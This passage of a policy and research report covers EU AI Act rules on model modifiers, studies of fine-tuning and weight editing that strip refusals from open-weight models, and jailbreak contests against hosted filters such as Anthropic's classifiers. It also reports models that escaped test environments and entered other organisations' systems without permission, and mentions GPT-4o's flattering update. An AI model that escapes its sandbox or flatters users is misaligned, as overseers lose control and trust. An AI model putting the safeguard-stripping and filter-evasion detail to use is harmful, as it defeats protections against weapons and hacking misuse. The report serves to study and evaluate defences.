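To qualify, the developer must publish the model's weights, its architecture and information on how to use it, under a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, change and share the model. The Commission rejects licences that allow only research, or that require a separate deal above a certain number of users. It accepts identity checks before a download, and proportionate limits on uses that would seriously endanger safety or fundamental rights. The developer can't charge for access, but it can sell optional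 support.

No model with systemic risk qualifies for the exemption. A provider can argue that its model doesn't belong in that class, but it can't use the model's safeguards as evidence. In the Commission's view, a model with good filters still poses systemic risk, which its provider must keep assessing and reducing, though the filters count towards meeting those duties. Disregarding filters when classifying a model is sensible if someone may later release the model as a file, since the filters would not go with it.

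### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Commission considers someone who modifies a model that others have trained to be the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

This threshold is very high for Alder. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per weight per token. Alder has 20 billion weights, so training it on 10 trillion tokens would take 6 × 20 billion × 10 trillion = 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. The threshold is a third of that, 4 × 10²³ operations, which is enough for further training on about 3.3 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning Alder on 10 million tokens to stop it refusing harmful requests would take about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly 1/330,000 of the threshold.

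If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much computation the original took, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. Alder's threshold would then fall to about 3.3 × 10²², which is still far more than an ordinary fine-tuning job uses.

The Commission reasons that such a large modification probably changes the model in ways its first developer couldn't foresee. It made the threshold relative because the same modification takes more computation on a larger model. It concedes that few modifications reach the threshold today. A modifier who reaches it has to document only the changes and the new training data, unless the original model has systemic risk. In that case the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties.

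Sun and colleagues doubt that computation is the right measure, because a little fine-tuning can get around a model's safety training, while a much larger update may change its behaviour less. Pacchiardi and colleagues would instead measure how far a model's behaviour has changed. Hacker and Holweg would classify modifications by type, treating system prompts and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial but jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safeguards, as substantial. Sun and colleagues reply that neither proposal defines what the model is.

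The criticism of the one-third rule is convincing on safety grounds. The rule spares thousands of small developers from paperwork, as the European Commission wanted, but it is a poor way to detect dangerous changes. The guidelines allow some flexibility because the underlying test is whether a change is significant, and the one-third figure is only indicative. On that reading, the Commission could still pursue someone who used very little computation to strip the safeguards from a model with systemic risk. But the Commission's *General FAQ* presents the figure as the condition itself, and a small developer could reasonably rely on that.

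A different rule applies when the original developer changes its own model. The European Commission treats every version that one provider derives from the same large training run as the same model, even if the provider sells it under a new name. A compressed version of Alder released by Alder's developer therefore counts as the same model as the original.

When a customer fine-tunes a model through an endpoint, the customer chooses the training data but the host keeps the weights. The Commission would decide case by case who had modified the model, and it names control of the weights as an important factor.

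### System controls as a duty of model providers

The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to reduce that risk, and it allows them to use measures beyond changes to the weights. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, includes system-level measures. According to Sun and colleagues, its Measure 5.1 covers input and output filters, staged access through an API, and safety tools for companies that build on the model.

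The Code therefore expects a model provider to use controls that are not part of the model. Sun and colleagues see no contradiction in this, because a company that sells weights and filters as one package is still supplying a model and keeps the duties of a model provider.

Companies that sign the Code can show that they comply with the law by following the Code. The Commission expects companies that do not sign to explain how their own measures meet the same duties, and warns that they may face more requests for information.

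Developers who publish weights can't enforce most of these measures. If Alder had systemic risk, its developer would have the same duty to reduce it that a host has, but would have to rely more on changing the weights or delaying the release.

### Enforcement and models used inside a company

The model duties have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models itself, and order providers to reduce risks or recall a model from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

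A recall would work well against an endpoint but would leave existing copies of a downloadable model in use.

The first big test of these powers may concern models inside their developers' own laboratories. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had left their test environments during trials of hacking ability and entered other organisations' systems without permission. The companies affected were Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, and three others. The Chinese business news site Yicai recounts this in *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026) and adds that EU officials asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that formal investigations could open that month.

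It is uncertain whether the law covers such tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers contest its reach.

The companies and the regulators can both cite Recital 97. It exempts a company's own model if the company uses it purely internally, the use isn't essential to a product or service for others, and it doesn't affect people's rights. It also excludes models used only for research and development before they go on the market. But it says models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

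The regulators' case may depend largely on which model escaped. It would be stronger if the company was testing a version of a model it already sold in the EU. A provider must manage systemic risk throughout a model's life, which under the Commission's guidelines starts with the large training run and includes later versions. A model from a new training run that nobody outside the company had used would be easier to defend as research. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

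### Three cases and what each remedy changed

There has not yet been a major ruling under the AI Act on the line between models and systems, but courts and regulators have dealt with similar disputes under older laws. Sun and colleagues discuss three such disputes.

In September 2025 a court in Shanghai's Xuhui district convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion app, of producing obscene materials for profit. The app ran on another company's language model and charged for subscriptions. The developers argued that the ability to write sexual content came with the model and that their app only passed it on. The court examined what they had added, including changes to the system prompt, safety settings and conversation design, and concluded that they had deliberately encouraged explicit chats.

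The penalty applied to the system's developers and not to the model. This fits the evidence that the app produced such material so regularly largely because of the developers' own choices. The case would have been harder if the app had used the model unchanged. The developers have appealed.

In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT. It objected, among other things, that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for using personal data to train the underlying model. OpenAI gave users more information and more control over their data, and the service returned the following month. The authority later fined the company €15 million.

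The Italian regulator's order applied to OpenAI's service in Italy, but part of the complaint was about the training of the weights. OpenAI did not say publicly whether it had removed or isolated any personal data in the model. The block put pressure on OpenAI because the company ran the service and could be made to change it. If the same weights had been available for download, people in Italy could have kept using them during the block.

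Clearview AI, an American company, collected photographs from public websites and turned each face into numbers that software could match against a new picture. By 2024 it had more than 50 billion images. The company argued that its face-matching algorithm was separate from this database. Under a 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union, it agreed to deny most private organisations in the US access to the database, and to deny everyone in Illinois access for five years. It could still sell the algorithm without the database.

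So the American remedy covered one part of the system but not the model. Regulators in the EU, Canada and Australia treated the numerical face records as biometric data about identifiable people, and Clearview can't operate in those places. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to privacy law, not to competing definitions of a model. The settlement also depended on Clearview keeping the database private, because limiting access would do little once others had copied it.

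### Export controls and product law

Chinese officials distinguish between a file and an endpoint much more sharply than the EU does. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A Chinese company could therefore let a customer in Jakarta use a restricted model on a server in Beijing, but would need permission to install the model in Jakarta.

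The difference makes sense because the two laws have different aims. The EU wants to protect people from what a model does, and a model can harm them as easily through an endpoint as through a file. An export control is meant to keep technology at home, and a company can do that and still earn money abroad by selling access through an endpoint. The draft also exempts technology already public through open-source releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released in November, would presumably qualify.

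The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (2024), most of which applies from December 2027, sets security requirements for connected products, including downloaded software and components sold separately. It covers a remote service only as part of a product, and only if the manufacturer is responsible for the service's design and the product needs the service for one of its functions. If the home robot's maker wrote the cloud software that plans the robot's movements, the Act covers that software. It probably doesn't cover an endpoint that the maker rents from an unrelated AI company.

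The Act defines software as computer code. An Alder container includes code, but a bare model file is mostly numbers, so it is unclear whether the file counts as software.

The revised Product Liability Directive (2024) lets people claim compensation for injuries, damaged property and lost personal data without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product whether it runs on a device or people reach it through the cloud. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product. A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to supply a safety update that was within its control.

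The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. If a university gives Alder away on those terms and a company builds it into a robot, anyone the robot injures because of a fault in Alder can claim against the robot maker but not the university.

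## Tampering experiments on downloaded weights

Removing a downloaded model's refusals takes so little computation that whoever does it will almost never become the model's legal provider under the European Commission's one-third rule. Several research groups have measured how much computation this takes and what the model can do afterwards. They tamper with the weights, usually by fine-tuning, and then test the altered model for dangerous knowledge or skills.

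### Why testers alter the weights

The most harmful answer testers find by prompting a model is only a lower bound on the worst it can give, because they can't try every prompt. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are far more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe. The bound is even looser for a model file, because the person who holds it can also retrain the model, edit its weights or alter its internal signals while it runs.

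Developers have often skipped tampering tests. Meta's reported safety testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include them, according to Che and colleagues. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found no public sign that Alibaba had tested Qwen-2.5 this way, and no published safety evaluations for DeepSeek's R1.

Che and colleagues compared prompting and tampering attacks on versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a downloadable model with 8 billion weights. They first applied eight methods of "unlearning", which is further training meant to erase a chosen subject, in this case biology that could help with weapons as well as medicine. This produced 65 altered models, which they attacked in eleven ways, five using prompts and six using tampering. They measured the results on the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test whose questions are harmless in themselves but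 cover what an expert in a weapons-related field would know. Random guessing scores about 25%.

| Version of Llama-3-8B | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Unlearned with Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Unlearned with Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Unlearned with Random Misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
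| Unlearned with Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% |

The best prompt attack on Representation Rerouting left the model scoring close to chance, so a tester who only had prompts would conclude that the method had worked. Fine-tuning brought back nearly all of the lost score, which shows that the knowledge was still in the weights. Each fine-tuning attack took at most 16 steps, where a step is one update to the weights. For six of the eight methods, a single step recovered more than 25 percentage points. TAR resisted fine-tuning much better, but the model it produced could barely write, scoring 0.12 for conversation against 0.78 for the original.

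A host can also tamper with its own model before launch to get a cautious estimate of what clever customers might extract through an endpoint. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. The UK's AI Security Institute then tried prompt attacks that it had kept secret from most of the team, and fine-tuning matched or beat those on 60 of the 65. The evidence comes from versions of one fairly small model, though, and a tampering test gives only a lower bound on what can be extracted, because someone may find a better attack.

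### OpenAI's worst-case study

OpenAI did this kind of testing before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They then took the attacker's role, applying OpenAI's best training methods to a nearly finished version of the model.

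In the first experiment, a round of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the outputs the trainer wants, brought the refusal rate on unsafe prompts close to 0%. The model's general abilities stayed intact.

The team next tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology. They trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions, including published laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted mistakes. On one test of long written answers about biological threats, the model as released scored about zero because it refused to answer. The retrained model beat the rough expert baseline of 20%. It was still worse than experts at finding faults in protocols, even though the team had trained it on that task.

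OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a hosted model that it had already judged to be below its "High" threshold for biological risk. A model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On OpenAI's tests, the retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than a version of o3 without refusals on one test and lower on the rest. On tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average, and about 3 to 5 points better than the downloadable DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

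Cybersecurity training achieved much less. The team used 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, and the rise in the model's score on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error. In simulated networks, which required chaining many steps together, neither the model nor o3 ever succeeded without hints. Removing refusals couldn't help because the original model had never refused these tasks. Most of its failures were general ones, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching a private copy of the code could make that many attempts, but that many on a live system would probably attract attention.

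OpenAI concluded that the release added little marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what existing tools already made possible. The study tended to overstate that risk because the team did not retrain the rival open models, so it compared gpt-oss at its worst with competitors that were not at theirs. But it also tended to understate the risk, because the training sets were small, the surrounding tools were basic, and nobody tried putting back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. The comparison with o3 is also out of date, since both hosted and downloadable models are now far more capable.

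Wallace and colleagues also point out that if each new open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can pass a marginal-risk test even as the overall risk rises past the threshold. They recommend that developers look at absolute risk as well.

### How the gap grows with size

OpenAI tested one model in depth, while Dombrowski and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI tested ten in less depth to find out whether removing safeguards has a greater effect on larger models. They used five Llama-3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion weights, and five Qwen-2.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion.

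Their measure multiplies two numbers:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on WMDP × share of dangerous requests the model complies with

The researchers wrote 1,111 dangerous requests about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, with a language model's help, to measure compliance. The safety gap is the difference between the product after the safeguards are removed and the product before. The researchers removed the safeguards either by fine-tuning or, without any training, by editing the weights directly to suppress refusals.

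Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while the stripped models complied with up to 95%. Accuracy hardly changed, so the safety training had made the models refuse these requests without reducing their ability to answer them.

Accuracy in biology rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama to about 85% for the largest. Suppose, to simplify, that both comply with 5% of requests before tampering and 95% after. The score, which is accuracy multiplied by compliance rate, then rises from 0.03 to 0.52 for the small model and from 0.04 to 0.81 for the large one, giving gaps of roughly 0.5 and 0.77. Before tampering, the two models look almost equally safe because both refuse most requests. A refusal rate measured before release is therefore a poor guide to which file is more dangerous to publish.

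The measure is crude. A model that knew no biology would still get 25% of the WMDP questions right by guessing, so it would score 0.25 if it complied with everything. The test questions are also harmless, and a model may be worse at answering dangerous ones. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their score may be too high for the second reason. They couldn't publish a test with real weapons questions and correct answers without creating a hazard.

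Fine-tuning typically lowered the Llama models' scores on ordinary trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Direct editing caused almost no loss, so an assessor shouldn't assume that tampering will make a model less capable.

### Adding resistance after training

If safety training only hides knowledge, developers can try to hide it better by training the finished model to resist later fine-tuning that would bring the knowledge back. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known attempt, TAR, which is in the last row of the table above.

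TAR starts with a model that has already gone through ordinary unlearning. The training software then plays both sides. In each of 750 rounds it runs simulated fine-tuning attacks, checks how much the attacks recovered, and adjusts the weights from before the attack so that the same attacks would have recovered less. In simplified form, it looks for weights θ that minimise

a × L_attack(θ′) + b × L_ordinary(θ)

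θ′ stands for the weights after a simulated attack. L_attack is high if the attack has restored the forbidden knowledge, and L_ordinary is high if the model has become worse at everything else. The numbers a and b set the balance between the two, and for biology the team used 4 and 1. When the team used L_attack to make the attacker's error as large as possible, the model learned to disrupt the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker recovered. Using L_attack to make the attacked model as uncertain as possible about the forbidden text blocked the whole simulated attack.

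Tamirisa and colleagues then tried 26 fine-tuning attacks on the biology version. The undefended model scored 70.5% on WMDP. The TAR model scored 28.1% before the attacks and an average of 35.2% after them, while models with the four rival defences scored between 61% and 66% after the attacks. TAR also lowered the model's score on a broad general-knowledge exam from 67.3% to 54.7%. It was much less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

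In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested TAR and RepNoise, a defence that trains a model to turn its internal representation of harmful requests into noise. They used the published models and the original teams' code. For RepNoise, almost their only change was to shuffle the order of the fine-tuning examples, and they ran each attack five times. In two settings, the worst of the five runs left the model about as harmful as one with no defence. TAR also failed when they repeated its original attacks with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the shuffling. Small changes to the training software, the attack settings or the wording of the test questions could also reverse the results.

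Chance matters because an attacker can try repeatedly and keep the best result. If an attack works one time in five, the probability that at least one of five independent tries succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A defence that holds on average may therefore give little protection against someone with time for several tries. *Representation Noising* (2024), which introduced RepNoise, reported in an appendix that the defence lasted through three passes over the attack data with one random seed but failed within one pass with another.

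Qi and colleagues suggest that developers make narrower claims, as the makers of safes do. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating does not cover an hour-long attack or the use of explosives. Qi and colleagues examined the claim that TAR could resist up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. In the revised version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues claim resistance to hundreds of steps.

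Work from 2026 has improved the testing more clearly than the defences. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) classifies fifteen defences, selects six, and confirms that each works at the start. It then continues the same attack for three full passes over the data, because the attacker alone decides when to stop. The defences weaken as training continues. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that the best unlearning methods withstand at most several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites cases in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples undid leading methods.

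A newer defence, BECON, seems to give more consistent results than RepNoise. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares the two over three random seeds. In one attack, RepNoise's harmfulness scores were about 16, 44 and 37, where lower is better, while BECON's were 27, 25 and 25. A test using only the first seed would have favoured RepNoise. In a second attack, both averaged about 33, but RepNoise's scores ranged from 10 to 46 and BECON's from 33 to 34. Consistency is useful in a defence, but three seeds is a small sample and neither method stopped the harm.

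*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) aims for a model that stays useful but can't learn a chosen skill even from fresh data, which is harder than keeping existing knowledge suppressed. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete test, because a person running a model at home can manipulate its prompts or internal signals with less effort and without changing the weights.

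### Removing the material before training

A developer can also keep hazardous text out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. The models differed mainly in how strictly the team filtered the data.

The filter works in two stages. A program looks for terms on a list, such as "pathogen", and passes any document that contains fewer than two of them. More than 90% of documents pass. A small trained classifier then decides which of the rest to drop. The strictest version skips the classifier and drops every document with two or more listed terms, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. This is simple, but it removes a lot of harmless biology. The two-stage filter used less than 1% of the computation that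 went into training the model.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than chance on the version of WMDP that is hardest to game. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing subject, using 305 million tokens of scientific text over 10,000 steps, and they still scored below the unfiltered one. The team reports that filtering was more than ten times as resistant to this tampering as the best defences that developers add after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid a rival defence but made no difference to the filtered models.

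The difference may arise because fine-tuning an unlearned model recovers knowledge it still has, whereas a model trained on filtered data has to learn the subject.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that ten thousand steps is still not much in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors and used roughly 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training. Anyone who can run it can probably run it for longer. The researchers expect the attacker's real difficulty to be finding good data. Creating the WMDP tests and datasets cost more than $200,000, and those contain only harmless stand-ins for the dangerous material. Nobody has established how much genuinely hazardous text an attacker would need.

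Filtering fails in a simpler way if someone puts the missing information in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and let the models read the relevant abstract before answering. The filtered models did well because they could use facts from the abstract that they had not learned in training.

A second defence, circuit breaking, trains the model to scramble its internal processing of harmful subjects. This stopped models from using the supplied abstract. But when the team combined fine-tuning with the abstract, every defence failed, including filtering and circuit breaking together.

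O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model adds little, because someone who can find the right paper can read it without a model. That is fair when one abstract answers the question, but less reassuring for a much stronger model that can search for fifty papers and work out how they fit together. A model of this size couldn't test that case. The same weakness can be useful on an endpoint, where a host could offer a filtered model to everyone and supply the restricted documents only to customers it trusts.

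The result also may not apply to every kind of harm. Filtering out toxic text has sometimes made models easier to provoke into producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. Casper and colleagues add that it seems to work for whole fields of science but not for narrow topics within them.

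The results for OpenAI's gpt-oss were less encouraging. Besides filtering out hazardous text, the company had cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in that way. They removed the refusals from both and found that gpt-oss was no worse at biology than its general ability would predict. Halving a dataset is a much weaker measure than removing every document that a filter catches, so the two studies don't really conflict. Casper and colleagues take them as a sign that the details of filtering matter a great deal, and complain that developers publish too few of them to compare methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the real-world effectiveness of all these safeguards as a key gap in the evidence.

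### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI has since tried removing data related to cyberattacks from a model near the frontier, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Dangerous skills are much harder to separate from useful ones in this field. Constantin reports that the removal cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

According to InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site summarising a Reuters report, the test is internal and has the model find and exploit software flaws in a controlled environment. Moonshot removed the material from the training text and the practice tasks for reinforcement learning. It said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that would raise the absolute limit of what models can do in cyberattacks, while keeping the model's general programming skills.

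The comparison shows that removing data can make a strong model measurably worse at hacking, as the failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%. But without the filtering, the new model would have gained 57.5 points on its predecessor. Filtering removed only 9.5 of those points, about a sixth, so the published model is still far better at hacking than the one it replaced. Much of the skill probably comes from general programming ability, since finding and fixing a flaw takes many of the same skills as exploiting it. Casper and colleagues had listed this overlap between attack and defence as an open problem for filtering.

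Moonshot compared two versions of its model as trained, before any hostile fine-tuning, so the figures don't measure resistance to tampering. If brief fine-tuning on hacking tasks would restore the 9.5 points, the filtering protects against casual users but does little against a determined attacker.

Kimi K3.1 Pro also differs from the Deep Ignorance experiment in more than size. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers from the model's similar size to Kimi K3 that the two share a base and differ mainly in their later training. If that is right, whatever Kimi K3 had already learned about hacking stayed in the weights, and Moonshot mostly withheld further practice. An attacker might be able to supply that practice. Training on OpenAI's 264 puzzles barely improved gpt-oss, which suggests this could be difficult, but gpt-oss was a much weaker model and failed for reasons unrelated to hacking.

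The most informative test would be to give the filtered and unfiltered versions the same hostile training and measure how long the difference between them lasts. Only Moonshot can run this test, because it has published only the filtered version. Outsiders can still retrain the published weights and measure how quickly the score rises back towards 90.5%.

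## Tests of safeguards on hosted endpoints

Outsiders can't retrain a model they reach only through an endpoint, so they rely on jailbreaks to get past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on most or all of the forbidden requests in a subject, such as biological weapons. Testers mainly measure how long skilled people need to find one. They also measure how many harmless requests a safeguard blocks and how much computation it adds, because a host will probably loosen a safeguard that is too annoying or too expensive.

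### How the filters work

Much of the published evidence on filters comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes the company's first design, which added two small models to the main one. One scored the user's prompt, and the other scored the answer as it was generated and could stop it partway. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples that followed a written list of permitted and forbidden content, so engineers could cover a new danger by changing the list and generating more examples.

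In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found attacks that worked because each filter checked only half of the exchange, either the prompt or the response. They replaced the prompt filter with one that checks both together. This took 50% more compute, so they looked for a lighter check to run first.

They settled on a probe. As a model computes an answer, it produces long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. The probe takes a weighted sum of these and turns it into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

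p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a stands for the activations, w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The main model has already computed a, so the probe adds very little computation. On a model with 27 billion weights, it would take about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate filter model with 4 billion weights would take about 8 billion.

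If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate filter model examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block it. Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because each one uses only a little computation and the user never notices.

### What the filter trials found

Cunningham and colleagues paid contestants to attack four versions of the system. The contestants had to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and an answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The team called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on at least six of the eight questions.

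| Filter system | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real traffic blocked | Added computation (first row = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter that reads both | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small filter model, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then a filter model | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

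The best-supported result is that the probe version needs less computation and would refuse fewer queries. Sharma and colleagues' original filters added 23% to the computation and refused 0.38% of real traffic. In December 2025 Anthropic ran the probe version in the background on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe passed 5.5% of the traffic to the filter model, and the system flagged 0.05%, or one query in 2,000. The flagged queries include any real attacks, so the rate of false refusals can't be higher than 0.05%.

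The gain in robustness is less certain, because successes were so rare. If the probe version were no better than the one before it, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none almost half the time. Even if it were no better than the system in the first row, there would be about a 12% chance of a result this good. (Both calculations treat the attempts as independent, which they weren't quite.)

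Nobody in the contest got the probe version to answer all eight questions, despite about 1,736 hours of effort. But Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the contest found universal jailbreaks for the version with two filter models, using automated tools and a lot of work. If nobody finds a universal jailbreak in a contest, that is evidence about what those entrants could do with the tools they had.

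An attack that gets past a filter may also make the model perform worse. One attack on the older filters cut Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science exam from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. The gap between those two scores worried the team because it suggests that someone could find an attack that reduces performance less.

### The UK AI Security Institute's attacks

Anthropic organised those trials of its own product. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, attacks the systems of several companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

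The effort needed to break safeguards had risen sharply for some systems. The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier system's safeguards in 10 minutes with a publicly known technique. Breaking the later system's safeguards took more than seven hours and a new technique. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

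Those seven hours apply to one of the most heavily defended subjects. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of the institute's attack team said that one model took about 5 hours to break on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful topics. Some companies' systems still fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks. The institute found that these systems could be broken about as quickly as open-weight models, so a badly defended endpoint may offer hardly more protection than a downloadable model.

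In a public attack contest, more capable models weren't reliably harder to break. Capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much money and work each company puts into its defences.

Attackers have improved too. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. That spring its team took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for the safeguards that stop OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from helping with hacking, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem in the deployed version prevented the institute from checking whether the final version worked.

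### Attacks on Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one set of weights as two products. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners who defend important software, while Claude Fable 5 went to everyone, with filters for hacking, biology and chemistry. When a filter triggers, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers, so most users who set off a false alarm still get a reply, though a somewhat worse one. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of early sessions never switched models.

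Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) contains the results of several attacks on the hacking filters:

- **Public contest.** About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours of work, produced no universal jailbreak and two that worked on a single task. The target was Opus 4.8 behind similar filters, not Fable 5 itself.
- **Private contest.** None of 2,000 submissions against Fable 5 succeeded.
- **Automated attacker.** It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, against 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards.
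- **UK AI Security Institute.** Its testers had a jailbreak for single questions within a few hours. After about two more days they sometimes got Fable 5 through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a whole one.

The contests probably understate what a serious attacker could do. Contestants had no API access, so they couldn't automate much, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. The institute had more freedom and got further in a few days. It also warned that its times for Fable 5 aren't comparable with those for other systems, because it was adapting its methods to long tasks during testing.

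Anthropic expected the filters to withstand only several days of continuous attack by top experts. That may be enough if the company notices the attack in time. Anthropic also tested the filters on a set of hacking problems, with nobody trying to evade them. The filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch and no jailbreak of critical severity.

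### Identity checks, rate limits and account closure

The same weights can be safe enough for one customer and too dangerous for another, so hosts increasingly sort customers before deciding which filters to apply. Anthropic does this with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI restricts GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 for security work, to verified researchers and organisations, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. These checks protect against strangers, but much less against a dishonest employee of an approved company or a thief with that employee's password.

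Rate limits are useful because finding a jailbreak takes many tries. Contestants against Anthropic's probe version averaged about 114 attempts an hour, and the one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, or around 3,400 attempts at the average pace. A cap of 200 requests a day would have made that search take 17 days. But the cap would also make the endpoint useless to a programmer whose software sends thousands of requests a day, and an attacker with ten accounts could finish in two days. A rate limit therefore depends on an identity check that stops people from opening multiple accounts.

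During those 17 days the host can also spot the attacker, if it keeps logs. One blocked request isn't enough reason to close an account. Suppose a host receives 10 million requests a day and blocks 0.05% of them, and 50 of the 10 million come from people who want a weapon. Even if the filter catches all 50, they make up only 1% of the 5,000 blocked requests. The rest come from chemistry students, novelists and others who don't want a weapon. The host has much better reason to close an account with 300 blocked requests in a week. Contestants presumably ran no risk of losing their accounts, so in this respect the contests were easier than a real attack.

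### Rolling back GPT-4o

OpenAI's reversal of the overly flattering GPT-4o update is the clearest example of what a host can do after a mistake. The dates come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

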